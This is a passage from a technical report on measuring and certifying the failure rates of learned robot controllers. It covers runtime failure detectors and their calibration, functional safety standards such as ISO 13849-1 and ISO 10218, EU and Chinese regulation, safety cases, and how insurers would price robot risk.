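Overall rates can also hide a serious fault. If a controller starts failing in half of the runs in one type of scene, and that type makes up 1% of all runs, the total failure rate rises only from 1% to about 1.5%. Scoring that type separately would show the problem within a few dozen of its runs. Waymo's engineers found the school-bus fault this way, while analysing an increase in one kind of event.

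Checking whether a measured rate still holds after deployment requires somebody to notice and record the failures. In a laboratory an evaluator watches every run, but in a home or warehouse many failures may go unreported.

### Signs that a run is about to fail

Runtime failure detectors compute a score repeatedly during a run and raise an alarm if it gets too high. One sign of trouble is disagreement between sampled actions. FIPER, the method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, samples a batch of possible movements from the same images and measures how scattered they are. It uses entropy instead of variance because, when either route around an obstacle would work, a controller may produce two tight clusters of movements, which have high variance but low entropy.

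FIPER also checks whether the images are unfamiliar. It trains a small network to match the outputs of a fixed random network on data from successful runs, and the error between them rises when the robot sees something new. A controller can often cope with an unfamiliar scene, so FIPER raises an alarm only if both scores are high over a short period.

Drawing extra samples takes time. In the tests reported in *SAFE* (2025), π0 took 1.5 times as long to compute ten movements as to compute one, and its variant π0-FAST took 2.2 times as long. SAFE avoids this delay by using internal features, the values in a VLA's last layer before it produces a movement. A small network, trained on successful and failed runs from several tasks, turns these values into a failure score in less than a millisecond. On simulated tasks that were not in its training data, the network gave a failed run a higher score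 than a successful one 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best alternative and 50% for guessing.

*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only the movements the controller already produces. Many controllers plan a new movement before finishing the old one, and a large difference between the overlapping parts suggests that the robot keeps changing its plan. The detector combines this difference with the size of the movement. Using only the first quarter of each run, it ranked a failed run above a successful one 74% of the time on unseen tasks, compared with 65% for a version of SAFE.

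Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, used a stricter test and got a different ranking. They counted an alarm only if it came no later than the mistake that caused the failure, and averaged the share of failures caught over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms at the start of a run would score 20%. On five sets of unseen simulated tasks, their own detector, VLA-TuG, scored 39–48%, the two versions of SAFE 24–51%, and their copy of ActProbe 14–30%. On unseen tasks with a real robot, VLA-TuG scored 26% and the better version of SAFE 25%, both only slightly better than random. The real-robot tests were small, but they give little reason to rely on such detectors for new tasks.

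Disagreement between samples can also be low when a controller is confidently wrong. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) moved the objects in LIBERO tasks, and π0.5's success rate fell to 21% in one group of tasks. Disagreement between its samples ranked failed runs above successful ones 48% of the time, no better than guessing, possibly because the controller kept reaching for the objects' old positions whatever noise it drew. When Lee and Har instead kept the noise fixed and made small random changes to the network's weights, the figure rose to 64%. Römer and colleagues compare separately trained copies of a controller for the same reason and report accuracy 8 points higher than existing methods.

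### Setting the alarm threshold

A failure score needs a threshold, and most of these methods set it by conformal calibration. In the simplest version, the tester makes $n$ successful runs and notes the highest score in each. For a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$th lowest of these scores, with

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil.$$

With 50 runs and $\alpha = 10\%$, $k$ is 46. A new successful run's score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking, so its chance of exceeding the threshold is 5 in 51, or 9.8%. The calculation works for any score, even one that predicts failure badly.

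The guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of calibration runs. For any one set of 50 runs, the true false-alarm rate could easily be 5% or 15%. Small sets also restrict how low a false-alarm limit the tester can set, since a 5% limit requires at least 19 successful runs and a 1% limit at least 99.

The guarantee covers only runs like those used for calibration, so it no longer holds under new conditions. For FIPER, the researchers calibrated on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one, with false-alarm targets that averaged 5.5%. Their tests then included altered objects and starting positions. With a threshold for which the guarantee holds in theory, FIPER caught 72% of failures but raised false alarms in 16% of successful runs. A more sensitive threshold without the guarantee caught 91% of failures but raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs.

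This kind of calibration also places no limit on missed failures, because it uses only successful runs. Podolinsky and colleagues set a threshold from both successful and failed runs, using exact binomial tests to limit false alarms and missed failures together. If no threshold can meet both limits, their method certifies none. They repeated the procedure 14 times, using ten sets of unseen tasks. For false-alarm limits of 15–50%, the method certified no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 repetitions, depending on the limit. When it certified one, both limits held every time on familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40–86% of cases, depending on the limit chosen, while the simple conformal threshold met its limit in at most 21%.

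A software update makes a new calibration necessary as well, particularly for a detector that uses internal features, since retraining changes them.

### What the alarms cost

Suppose a controller fails in 5% of runs, and a detector catches 80% of the failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of successful runs. Out of 1,000 runs, 50 would fail. The detector catches 40 of them and misses 10, so 1% of all runs end in an undetected failure. It also interrupts 95 of the 950 runs that would have succeeded. In total it interrupts 135 runs, or 13.5%, and fewer than a third of those would have failed.

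The table repeats the calculation for FIPER's two thresholds and for a more reliable controller.

| Failures caught / false alarms | Controller's failure rate | Undetected failures | Runs interrupted | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 10% | 5% | 1.0% | 13.5% | 30% |
| 72% / 16% (FIPER) | 5% | 1.4% | 18.8% | 19% |
| 91% / 35% (FIPER, more sensitive) | 5% | 0.45% | 37.8% | 12% |
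| 80% / 10% | 0.1% | 0.02% | 10.1% | 0.8% |

The less often a controller fails, the larger the share of alarms that are false. In the last row, more than 99 alarms out of 100 are false, and anyone who has to respond to them will probably stop taking them seriously. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate that at least 58–71% of their detector's alarms are correct, but more than half of the runs in their data were failures. The share of correct alarms would be much lower if the same detector were used on a robot that usually succeeds.

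The share of failures a detector catches is also an estimate. If it detects 40 of 50 failed runs, the estimated share is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%. At a 5% failure rate, undetected failures could then be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7% of all runs. Collecting 50 failures takes about 1,000 runs at that rate, and about 50,000 if only 1 run in 1,000 fails. Testers can provoke failures to save time, but these may be easier or harder to detect than the failures that happen in use.

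### Stopping in time

An alarm prevents harm only if the robot can still stop safely. Many detectors compute a new score only when the controller plans a new movement. In Podolinsky and colleagues' main simulated tests, this happened every 0.4 seconds, so a gripper moving at 25 centimetres a second would travel 10 centimetres between scores. Cowling's π0.5 planned a new movement about every 1.8 seconds, so the same gripper would travel about 45 centimetres.

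Stopping can also be dangerous. A robot arm that freezes while pouring hot water may keep pouring, and a car that stops on a freeway may cause a crash. Waymo's update therefore makes its vehicles slow down when they may be in a construction zone, and the company gave its remote staff more ways to help. Podolinsky and colleagues showed a robot that paused after an alarm, moved its gripper towards the right object and finished the task, but they did not measure how often such corrections work.

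Most of these detectors learn to predict task failure rather than danger. If a robot drops a knife while completing its task, the run is still labelled a success in the calibration data, so the threshold is set to let similar runs continue. Protection against injury therefore depends more on a separate stop function, which is assessed under safety standards independently of the controller.

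## What failure rates do safety standards and laws ask for?

Safety standards limit how often a machine's protective functions, such as an automatic stop, may fail dangerously. For an industrial robot's protective stop, the usual limit is one dangerous failure per million hours. No standard or law described below is known to set a comparable limit for a learned controller's behaviour. A manufacturer can instead certify the stop and assume nothing about the controller, but this works only if stopping makes the robot safe, and a humanoid falls over when it loses power.

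### How functional safety works

Functional safety covers protection that depends on a control system working correctly. In a typical robot cell, a laser scanner detects a person, a logic unit processes the signal, and switches called contactors cut the power to the motors. Together these parts perform one safety function, a protective stop. They are separate from the controller that chooses the arm's movements.

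If the scanner breaks and stops the arm unnecessarily, the failure wastes time but hurts nobody. A dangerous failure leaves the arm able to keep moving when somebody walks in. PFH is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. ISO 13849-1, a basic standard for safety-related machine controls, uses PFH to define five performance levels (PL). IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses it to define four safety integrity levels (SIL). The table compares the two scales, with performance levels taken from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*.

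| Dangerous failures per hour (PFH) | ISO 13849-1 | IEC 61508 | Average time between dangerous failures, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | PL a | – | 1.1 years |
| $3\times10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | PL b | SIL 1 | 11 years |
| $10^{-6}$ to $3\times10^{-6}$ | PL c | SIL 1 | 38 years |
| $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | PL d | SIL 2 | 114 years |
| $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | PL e | SIL 3 | 1,140 years |
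| $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | – | SIL 4 | 11,400 years |

ISO 13849-1 used to call PFH a probability. The 2023 edition renamed it an average frequency without changing anything technical, according to *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers. The standard applies to safety functions that a machine needs more than once a year.

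Designers choose the required level by considering how badly someone could be hurt, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. For industrial robots, ISO 10218-2:2025 provides default levels, listed in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. A protective stop needs PL d or SIL 2, as does the function that limits a robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 millimetres a second. An emergency stop button needs only PL c or SIL 1. The 2011 edition required PL d for almost all safety functions. Designers can now depart from the defaults if they carry out and document a more thorough risk assessment. A companion standard, ISO 10218-1, has a class for robots too weak to pose a significant hazard, and these usually need only PL b.

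### How engineers calculate a PFH

Engineers calculate a stop function's PFH from the failure rates of its parts, because a 114-year test is impractical. Suppose a contactor fails dangerously once every 100 years (876,000 hours) on average. A stop that relies on this contactor alone has a PFH of about 1.1 in a million, which falls in the band for PL c.

Adding a second contactor means that both have to fail before the stop is lost. If a daily test reveals any single failure, the chance of two unrelated failures on the same day is negligible. But some causes, such as overheating, can disable both contactors together. If 2% of failures are of this kind, they contribute

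$$0.02\times 1.1\times10^{-6}\approx 2\times10^{-8}$$

dangerous failures an hour. That falls in the band for PL e, although the level also depends on the circuit's structure, its self-checks and how developers produced its software. The designer adds the PFH values of the sensor, logic unit and contactors to get the figure for the whole function. For more complicated designs, ISO has drafted a technical report, ISO/DTR 13849-3, with a formula based on Markov models, which track how a system moves between working, partly failed and failed states.

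### Random and systematic faults

These calculations cover random hardware faults, which occur when parts wear out or break. Identical contactors fail at different times, and engineers can estimate a failure rate from the records of many of them. A systematic fault is a mistake in the specification, design or software. Every copy of the product has it from the start, and it can cause a failure whenever the triggering conditions occur. Software doesn't wear out, so no table of component data gives its failure rate.

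Standards address systematic faults by regulating how a system is developed. According to DGUV, ISO 13849-1 now explicitly requires a functional safety plan to prevent mistakes in specification, implementation and later modification. The standard's software rules require reviews, tests and documentation at each stage, with stricter measures for higher performance levels. Software can therefore meet the requirements for PL d because its developers followed the prescribed methods, without anyone having measured a failure rate below one in a million hours.

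A learned controller's failures are systematic in this sense, even if the controller draws random numbers. Every robot with the same weights has the same probability of failing in a given scene, and replacing the hardware won't lower it. The usual process is also hard to apply, because a reviewer can trace a line of code back to a requirement but can't do this for one weight among billions. DGUV notes that the software section of ISO 13849-1 contains no specific requirements for software that uses AI.

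The distinction is partly a convention. Software failures also occur at some rate in use, because the scenes a robot encounters are unpredictable, but that rate depends heavily on the operating conditions. Moving a learned controller from one warehouse to another could change its failure rate much more than the same move would change a contactor's.

### From failures per run to failures per hour

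Suppose an arm makes 60 runs an hour, 1 run in 1,000 includes a dangerous motion, and a person is within reach 1% of the time. If people come and go independently of the dangerous motions, the number of dangerous encounters per hour is

$$60\times\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{100}=0.0006.$$

This is 6 encounters in 10,000 hours, or about one every ten weeks of continuous work. Not every encounter would cause an injury. But the independence assumption is optimistic, because a hand reaching across the table changes the camera images and may confuse the controller. If dangerous motions were ten times as common with a person present, there would be 6 encounters in 1,000 hours.

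The figure of 0.0006 measures how often a person would need protection from the controller. It can't be compared directly with a PFH, which counts failures of a safety function, because the controller doesn't perform one. The figure also includes how often people are within reach. PFH leaves that out because designers take it into account earlier, when they choose the required performance level. The arm could be acceptable behind a fence even though 0.0006 is 600 times the PL d limit.

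To reduce unprotected encounters to one per million hours, the stop function must fail in no more than 1 of every 600 encounters.

Hardware faults use up little of that allowance. If a stop fails at the highest rate PL d allows, and a daily test reveals any failure, a fault would go unnoticed for 12 hours on average. The stop would then be out of order 0.0012% of the time, and dangerous encounters would coincide with those periods about 7 times in a billion hours.

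Now suppose that the hardware works but the scanner misses 1 person in 100, perhaps because people sometimes reach in above its beam. Unprotected encounters would then occur 6 times in a million hours, more than 800 times as often. The PFH doesn't include these misses if the scanner is working as specified. They result from a poor specification, which is a systematic fault. A stop can also detect everyone but act too late. ISO 13849-1 therefore requires designers to write down what event must trigger the stop and how quickly the machine must reach a safe state.

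### Three million hours

By the rule of three, a tester needs about 3 million failure-free hours to show, by testing alone, that a dangerous event happens less than once in a million hours. That would take one robot 342 years of running nonstop, or 1,000 robots about four months. At 60 runs an hour, the test would include 180 million runs, and a person or a program would have to check each one for dangerous behaviour. The limit for PL e is one dangerous event in 10 million hours, which would require ten times as many hours and runs.

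Manufacturers of ordinary stop functions avoid such tests by calculating the PFH from component data, but nobody has equivalent data for the parts of a neural network.

### Putting a conventional safeguard around the controller

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers two ways to combine AI with a safety function. Engineers can use a conventional safety function to protect people from an AI-controlled machine, or they can use AI inside the safety function itself.

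With a conventional safeguard, engineers can assume that the controller might command any movement at any time. As IBF Solutions explains, ISO 10218-2 now includes the rules for robots that share a space with people. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down or stops as a person approaches. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps the force and pressure of that contact below set limits. Neither method depends on why the arm is moving, so the evidence for the safeguard remains valid when developers retrain the controller, provided the robot's tools, loads and tasks stay the same.

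A robot that stops whenever someone is within reach loses 36 seconds of work an hour if people are there 1% of the time, but a robot helping someone cook would hardly move. Force limits let a robot work closer to people, although a knife concentrates even a gentle push on a very small area and can exceed the pressure limit. Stopping the robot also has no effect on things it has already let go of, such as a falling pan or spilled oil.

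A fixed arm is usually safe once its motors lose power and its brakes hold it still, but a two-legged humanoid needs power to stay upright. Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* lists the possible consequences of a fall as a collision with someone nearby, a dropped load and a battery fire.

False alarms therefore become dangerous as well. Suppose a needless stop cuts a humanoid's power once in 100 hours, and a person is close enough to be hit 1% of the time. These stops alone would cause one dangerous fall in 10,000 hours. If the robot stops because a person has come close, someone will be nearby almost every time. Engineers can make the robot detect people from further away, keep everyone outside the area where it could fall, or have it crouch before the power goes off. Crouching requires working motors and a working balance controller, so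 both become part of the safety function. If that controller is a neural network, the conventional safeguard again depends on learned behaviour.

Existing standards largely leave out robots that need active control to stay balanced. BSI, the British standards body, points out that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and that ISO 13482, for personal care robots, does not cover industrial settings. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill the gap. By June 2026, ISO had begun consulting its members on a committee draft. The draft covers actively balanced robots only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and does not cover homes. A separate Part 2 will deal with how companies install and use the robots. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta,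 a company that takes part in the working group, describes a three-year schedule that started in July 2025 and would therefore end around mid-2028.

### Certifying the learned part

Some safety functions may need AI, for example to distinguish a person from a box on a crowded factory floor. Suppose a neural network must stop a robot arm each time someone enters its cell, which happens six times an hour. If every missed person counts as a dangerous failure, a limit of one such failure per million hours allows the network to miss 1 entry in 6 million. Demonstrating this would take about 18 million independent entries without a miss.

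An assessor could reply that a missed person is a systematic fault and doesn't belong in the PFH. The hardware running the network might then comfortably meet PL d, but the standard would set no numerical limit on misses, which are the main danger. If misses do count towards the PFH, it is almost impossible to demonstrate that the system meets the limit.

ISO and IEC are developing a three-part technical specification, TS 22440, to deal with this. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will contain requirements for use together with existing functional safety standards. Under ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal*, Part 2 would give guidance on methods and system designs, both for AI inside a safety function and for conventional protection around AI. Part 3 will contain examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11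 April 2026. The published scopes describe risk factors, processes and techniques but mention no target failure rate.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Its safety requirements are mostly absolute and set no maximum failure rate. In the consolidated text, errors in the control logic "shall not lead to hazardous situations", and a power failure must not lead to them either. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must stay within their defined task and movement space. Manufacturers must consider the probability and severity of injuries in their risk assessment.

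No one can guarantee that a learned controller will never make an error. A conventional safeguard can still satisfy the requirement on control logic, because an error that leads to a safe stop doesn't create a hazard. This is harder for a humanoid, whose manufacturer also has to explain why a power failure is not hazardous. Under the Regulation, if the state of the art cannot fully meet a requirement, the manufacturer has to come as close as possible.

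The Regulation requires a stricter conformity assessment for certain products, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", and the term's meaning is disputed. The certification company Intertek (2025) argues that the term covers networks that developers trained and then froze before sale, which is how most machine learning reaches the market. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties, which suggests that a frozen network has only the first.

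The wording favours the narrower reading. If every trained network were self-evolving, the words about machine learning would add little. The preamble also supports this reading, because it describes machines that learn to perform new actions and risks that arise during a product's life as its behaviour evolves. But the broader reading fits the rule's purpose better, since a frozen network with an undiscovered blind spot can be just as dangerous as one that keeps learning.

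The dispute may matter less in practice for now, because a frozen network that detects people would probably need an outside assessment on either reading. Devices that detect people are on a second list in the Regulation, whatever technology they use. Manufacturers of products on that list can avoid an outside assessment only if they apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The EU has officially recognised these standards as a way to show compliance. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body that studies occupational risks, states that no harmonised standard yet deals with AI under the Regulation.

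Official guidance is incomplete too. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the European Commission had released four chapters of its own guide by November 2026, but the editors had not fully agreed on the chapter on AI safety functions. The EU recognised the 2025 robot standards in September 2026, but under the old Directive, which the Regulation replaces less than five months later.

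### The amended AI Act

Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI would otherwise have applied in addition to the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP observes that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust but sets no numerical threshold, so the new rules will include a failure rate only if the Commission adds one.

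The new requirements will cover only high-risk AI. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the two conditions for machinery. The AI must be a safety component or a regulated product in its own right, and the product must need a third-party assessment. AI can be a safety component because its purpose is protection, as with a vision system that stops a robot when a person enters its cell, or because its failure would endanger people, as with an AI system that aims a crop sprayer. The draft predates the amendment, but the amended definition still covers both cases.

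A learned arm controller could easily qualify on the second ground. But neither of the Machinery Regulation's lists for stricter assessment includes industrial robots as such. The EU could therefore treat the learned camera system that stops an arm as high-risk, while letting the manufacturer itself assess the learned controller that moves the arm. This is defensible if the stop function covers every serious hazard. It is much less defensible for a robot carrying hot oil, where stopping the arm may not prevent serious harm.

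### China's humanoid standards

Robot Today reports that China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology released a national framework of standards for humanoid robots on 28 February 2026. The framework covers the vision-language-action models that control many of these robots and grades their intelligence on a five-level scale. It also includes targets for the mean time between failures and measures of task success. The report mentions no maximum rate of dangerous behaviour. A target for the mean time between failures does not set one, because it can count harmless failures together with dangerous ones.

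The Chinese grade applies to a robot wherever it is used, whereas ISO 10218 requires an assessment of each application. The grade could make products easier to compare, but it can't replace a failure rate, which changes with the operating conditions.

| Document | Status | Numerical failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13849-1:2023 | Published | PFH for safety functions, no specific rules for AI software |
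| ISO 10218:2025 | Published, recognised by the EU in September 2026 | Default PL and SIL for safety functions |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026 | None in the published scope |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development, comments on a draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026 | None in the published scopes |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | None in its requirements for control systems |
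| EU AI Act, as amended | Equivalent rules for machinery due by 2 August 2028 | None |
| China's humanoid framework | Released in February 2026 | Targets for time between failures, no reported limit on dangerous behaviour |

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers divide the main claim into smaller ones until they can support each with a test, a calculation or an inspection. In *Assuring the safe deployment of AI-enabled robotics in industrial contexts*, Hawkins and McDermid (2026) propose a framework that combines ethics, system-level safety engineering and evidence about the AI in one safety case. Their examples include autonomous factory vehicles and humanoid robots.

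A small part of a safety case for the arm with 60 runs an hour could look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 run in 1,000 includes a dangerous motion | 2,995 runs in the operating conditions, none of them dangerous | 6 dangerous motions in 100 hours |
| A person is within reach at most 1% of the time | Records of who enters the cell and for how long | 6 dangerous encounters in 10,000 hours |
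| The stop fails in fewer than 1 in 600 encounters | About 1,800 staged encounters with a dummy, without a miss | 1 unprotected encounter in a million hours |
| Hardware faults add very little | PFH calculation and a daily test | Less than 1 more in 100 million hours |

The 2,995 runs take 50 hours and the staged encounters perhaps a few weeks, compared with 3 million hours for a direct test. Testing is shorter because the method multiplies separate figures, which again assumes that the controller and the stop fail independently. If the stop misses 1 in 20 of the encounters in which the controller behaves dangerously, the true rate is 30 times the calculated limit. The staged encounters should therefore reproduce the conditions in which the controller is most likely to behave dangerously. The two test results are also 95% bounds, so the tester can be only 90% confident that both hold, even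 if the entry records are exact.

A safety case is harder to judge than a single number. Two competent assessors can disagree about whether the list of hazards is complete, and the manufacturer, who usually writes the case, has a reason to find it convincing. The argument also doesn't cover dangers that nobody thought of. But a single number depends on the same assumptions about operating conditions, exposure and independence, and an assessor can't examine them from the number alone. A safety case also shows which evidence to replace after a change. After retraining the arm's controller, for example, developers must repeat the 2,995 runs and recheck the staged encounters, but they can keep the evidence in the other two rows.

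## What would an insurer need to price the risk?

To price the risk of a robot, an insurer has to estimate how many claims it will lead to, how much they will cost, and how wrong those estimates could be. A measured failure rate helps little with this, because most failed runs cost nobody any money. The controller's randomness from run to run matters least, since it averages out over a large fleet. The claim rate is a bigger difficulty, because it is poorly known and all robots with the same software share it.

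### Building a premium

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 identical robots for a year. If each leads to 0.01 claims a year on average, and the average claim costs $20,000, the insurer should expect to pay out $200 per robot. Actuaries call this the pure premium. The insurer also needs money for staff, brokers and profit, and a loading, which is an extra charge for the risk that claims turn out worse than expected. If expenses and profit take a share $e$ of the premium,

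$$\text{premium}=\frac{\text{claims per robot-year}\times\text{cost per claim}+\text{loading}}{1-e}.$$

With $e=35\%$ and no loading, the premium is $308.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar formula for software agents, AI programs that carry out computer tasks with little supervision. The formula multiplies probability, severity and exposure by factors for the system's safeguards, the industry it works in, and the risk that one cause produces many claims at once. The paper also proposes measuring exposure by actual use, as some car insurers do with driving data. A robot-year is a crude unit because it counts a robot that works two hours a week the same as one that runs continuously.

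The cost per claim can be as hard to estimate as the number of claims. Suppose 99 claims out of 100 cost $10,000 and the other costs $1 million. The average is $19,900, and about half of it comes from the one large claim. An insurer that receives ten claims a year has a 60% chance of seeing no million-dollar claim in its first five years. If it sees none, it would estimate the average cost at $10,000, about half the true value.

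### From a failed run to a claim

A laboratory failure rate is only the first figure an insurer needs to price the risk. The table shows the calculation for one robot arm that makes 120,000 runs a year. All the shares are invented for illustration.

| Step | Share | Number per year |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | – | 120,000 |
| Runs that fail | 5% | 6,000 |
| Failures that damage something or hurt someone | 1 in 10,000 | 0.6 |
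| Losses large enough for somebody to claim | 1 in 20 | 0.03 |
| Claims that the policyholder has to pay | 1 in 3 | 0.01 |

Laboratory tests usually measure only the 5%. If each of the other three shares is too low by a factor of three, the true claim rate is 27 times the estimate. The chain also leaves out damage done during successful runs. A lower failure rate doesn't always mean fewer claims, because a retrained controller that no longer freezes at the start could fail half as often and still break just as many plates.

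Which failures cost the insurer money depends on the policy. A robot that stops working hurts nobody, but its owner may lose a day's production. According to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile*, the American insurer Axis covers such losses when a software update or sensor fault takes a robot offline. The same failure would hardly matter under a policy that covers only injuries to visitors.

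Liability is a separate question from cause. Madhok, an analyst at the insurance broker Willis, gives the example of a humanoid that drops a heavy box on a contractor in a warehouse. The manufacturer may be liable for a design flaw, the software developer for an algorithm that misjudged the robot's balance, the operator for poor training, or a maintenance company for a faulty sensor. Each may have a different insurer. For AI systems in general, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re reported in April 2026 that liability usually falls on the organisation using the system, partly because vendors cap their own liability by contract. Two identical robots with the same accident rate can therefore have different claim rates if their owners signed different contracts.

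Madhok cites 77 robot-related accidents with 93 injuries in US workplace data from 2015 to 2022. An actuary can't turn those figures into a rate without knowing how many hours robots worked near people. The period also ended before generative controllers were common.

### How many claims are enough?

Actuaries have a classical standard for when a record is large enough to use by itself. If claims arrive independently at a steady rate, a count with an expected value of $n$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}$. For the count to fall within 5% of its expected value 90% of the time, $1.645\sqrt{n}$ must be no more than $0.05n$, so

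$$n\ge\left(\frac{1.645}{0.05}\right)^2\approx 1{,}082.$$

The 1,000 robots in the example would need 108 years to produce that many claims, which would be enough to estimate only how often claims occur. With the mix of $10,000 and $1 million claims described above, estimating the total cost equally well would take about 27,600 claims.

Insurers with fewer claims use credibility weighting. They combine the fleet's own claim rate with a rate from comparable business:

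$$\text{estimate}=Z\times\text{own rate}+(1-Z)\times\text{comparable rate}.$$

Under the classical rule, the weight $Z$ is $\sqrt{n/1{,}082}$, where $n$ is the number of claims. Suppose the robots produce 20 claims in their first year, twice the rate for conventional machines. The weight is then 0.14, so the estimate rises only from 0.01 to about 0.0114 claims per robot.

This rule takes no account of how good the comparison is. A later method, which the actuary Hans Bühlmann introduced in 1967, does. Its weight is

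$$Z=\frac{w}{w+K},$$

where $w$ is the exposure and $K$ is the chance variation in claims per unit of exposure divided by the variance of the true rates among comparable fleets. If those true rates average 0.01 and have a standard deviation of 0.002, $K$ is 2,500 robot-years, and one year's record gets a weight of 0.29. If the standard deviation is 0.01, because the comparison with conventional machines is little more than a guess, $K$ is only 100 and the weight is 0.91. The robots' own record is no more precise in the second case. It gets more weight because the alternative is so poor.

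So actuaries can fairly reply to the sceptics that they routinely price risks with thin data. They can quote a price with fewer than 1,082 claims, and they also use other evidence. Trout and colleagues point out that nuclear insurers vary their premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which concerns the most advanced AI systems, argues that even a crude premium is useful because it makes developers face future costs they would otherwise play down.

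The reply is weaker where it is doubtful that the robots are comparable. Most claims experience with robots comes from machines that repeat fixed movements behind a fence, and they have little in common with a robot that uses a learned controller to clear tables among hospital visitors.

### Chance and shared uncertainty

If 1,000 robots average 0.01 claims each per year, the expected total is 10 claims a year. If the insurer knows that rate and the claims are independent, the yearly total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3. The sources of this chance variation include the noise that a generative controller draws, slippery cups and badly placed hands.

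Now suppose the insurer is unsure of the rate itself, with a standard deviation of 0.01. All the robots run the same software, so if the rate is too high for one, it is too high for all. For $n$ robots with an average rate $\lambda$ and a standard deviation $\tau$ for the shared rate, the variance of the total is

$$n\lambda+n^2\tau^2.$$

With 1,000 robots the variance is 10 + 100, so the standard deviation is about 10 instead of 3. The table shows what happens as the fleet grows, assuming that every claim costs $20,000 and that the insurer sets its loading at half a standard deviation of the total cost.

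| Robots | Expected claims | SD, known rate | SD, uncertain rate | Loading per robot, known rate | Loading per robot, uncertain rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | $100 | $141 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 10.5 | $32 | $105 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 100.5 | $10 | $100 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 1,000.5 | $3 | $100 |

Pooling more robots nearly eliminates the loading for chance, but the loading for the shared rate stays at about $100. For the fleet of 1,000, the shared-rate loading raises the full premium from $308 to $469.

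Uncertainty about the claim rate also makes bad years far more likely. If the rate is known, the chance of 30 or more claims from 1,000 robots is about 1 in 4 million. If the rate is uncertain and follows an exponential distribution with the example's mean and standard deviation, the chance is nearly 6%.

Experience reduces this uncertainty quickly while the software stays the same. After one year with ten claims, the standard deviation of the shared rate falls from 0.01 to about 0.003, and that of the next year's total falls from 10.5 to 4.4. A software update can undo much of this reduction.

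### One fault in every robot

A faulty update can also cause many claims at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that an update makes 200 of the 1,000 robots damage something. On average, this adds two claims a year, or $40 per robot to the pure premium. But in the year it happens, the insurer faces 200 extra claims costing $4 million, which is more than eight years of premiums at $469 a robot. The insurer can spread this risk by covering robots from other developers, but covering more robots with the same software increases the loss in proportion.

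In the Waymo recall, 12 of the 13 construction-zone events happened on two days, which shows how such faults cluster. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) analyses the same problem for businesses that rely on one AI model. Their losses are not independent, and a premium large enough to cover all of them failing together would be more than customers would pay. But at a meeting described in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, analysts at the broker Guy Carpenter argued that AI alone doesn't create the kinds of single point of failure that usually concern catastrophe modellers. They were discussing cyber insurance, though, and a fleet that downloads the same weights overnight is more clearly exposed to shared failure.

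Operators can limit the damage by updating a few robots first. If 50 robots receive the faulty update and the operator stops there, the expected number of claims falls from 200 to 10. An insurer could make this a condition of cover, much as cyber insurers require customers to use multi-factor authentication. Updating in stages won't help with a fault that appears only months later, such as one triggered by snow, because every robot will have the update by then.

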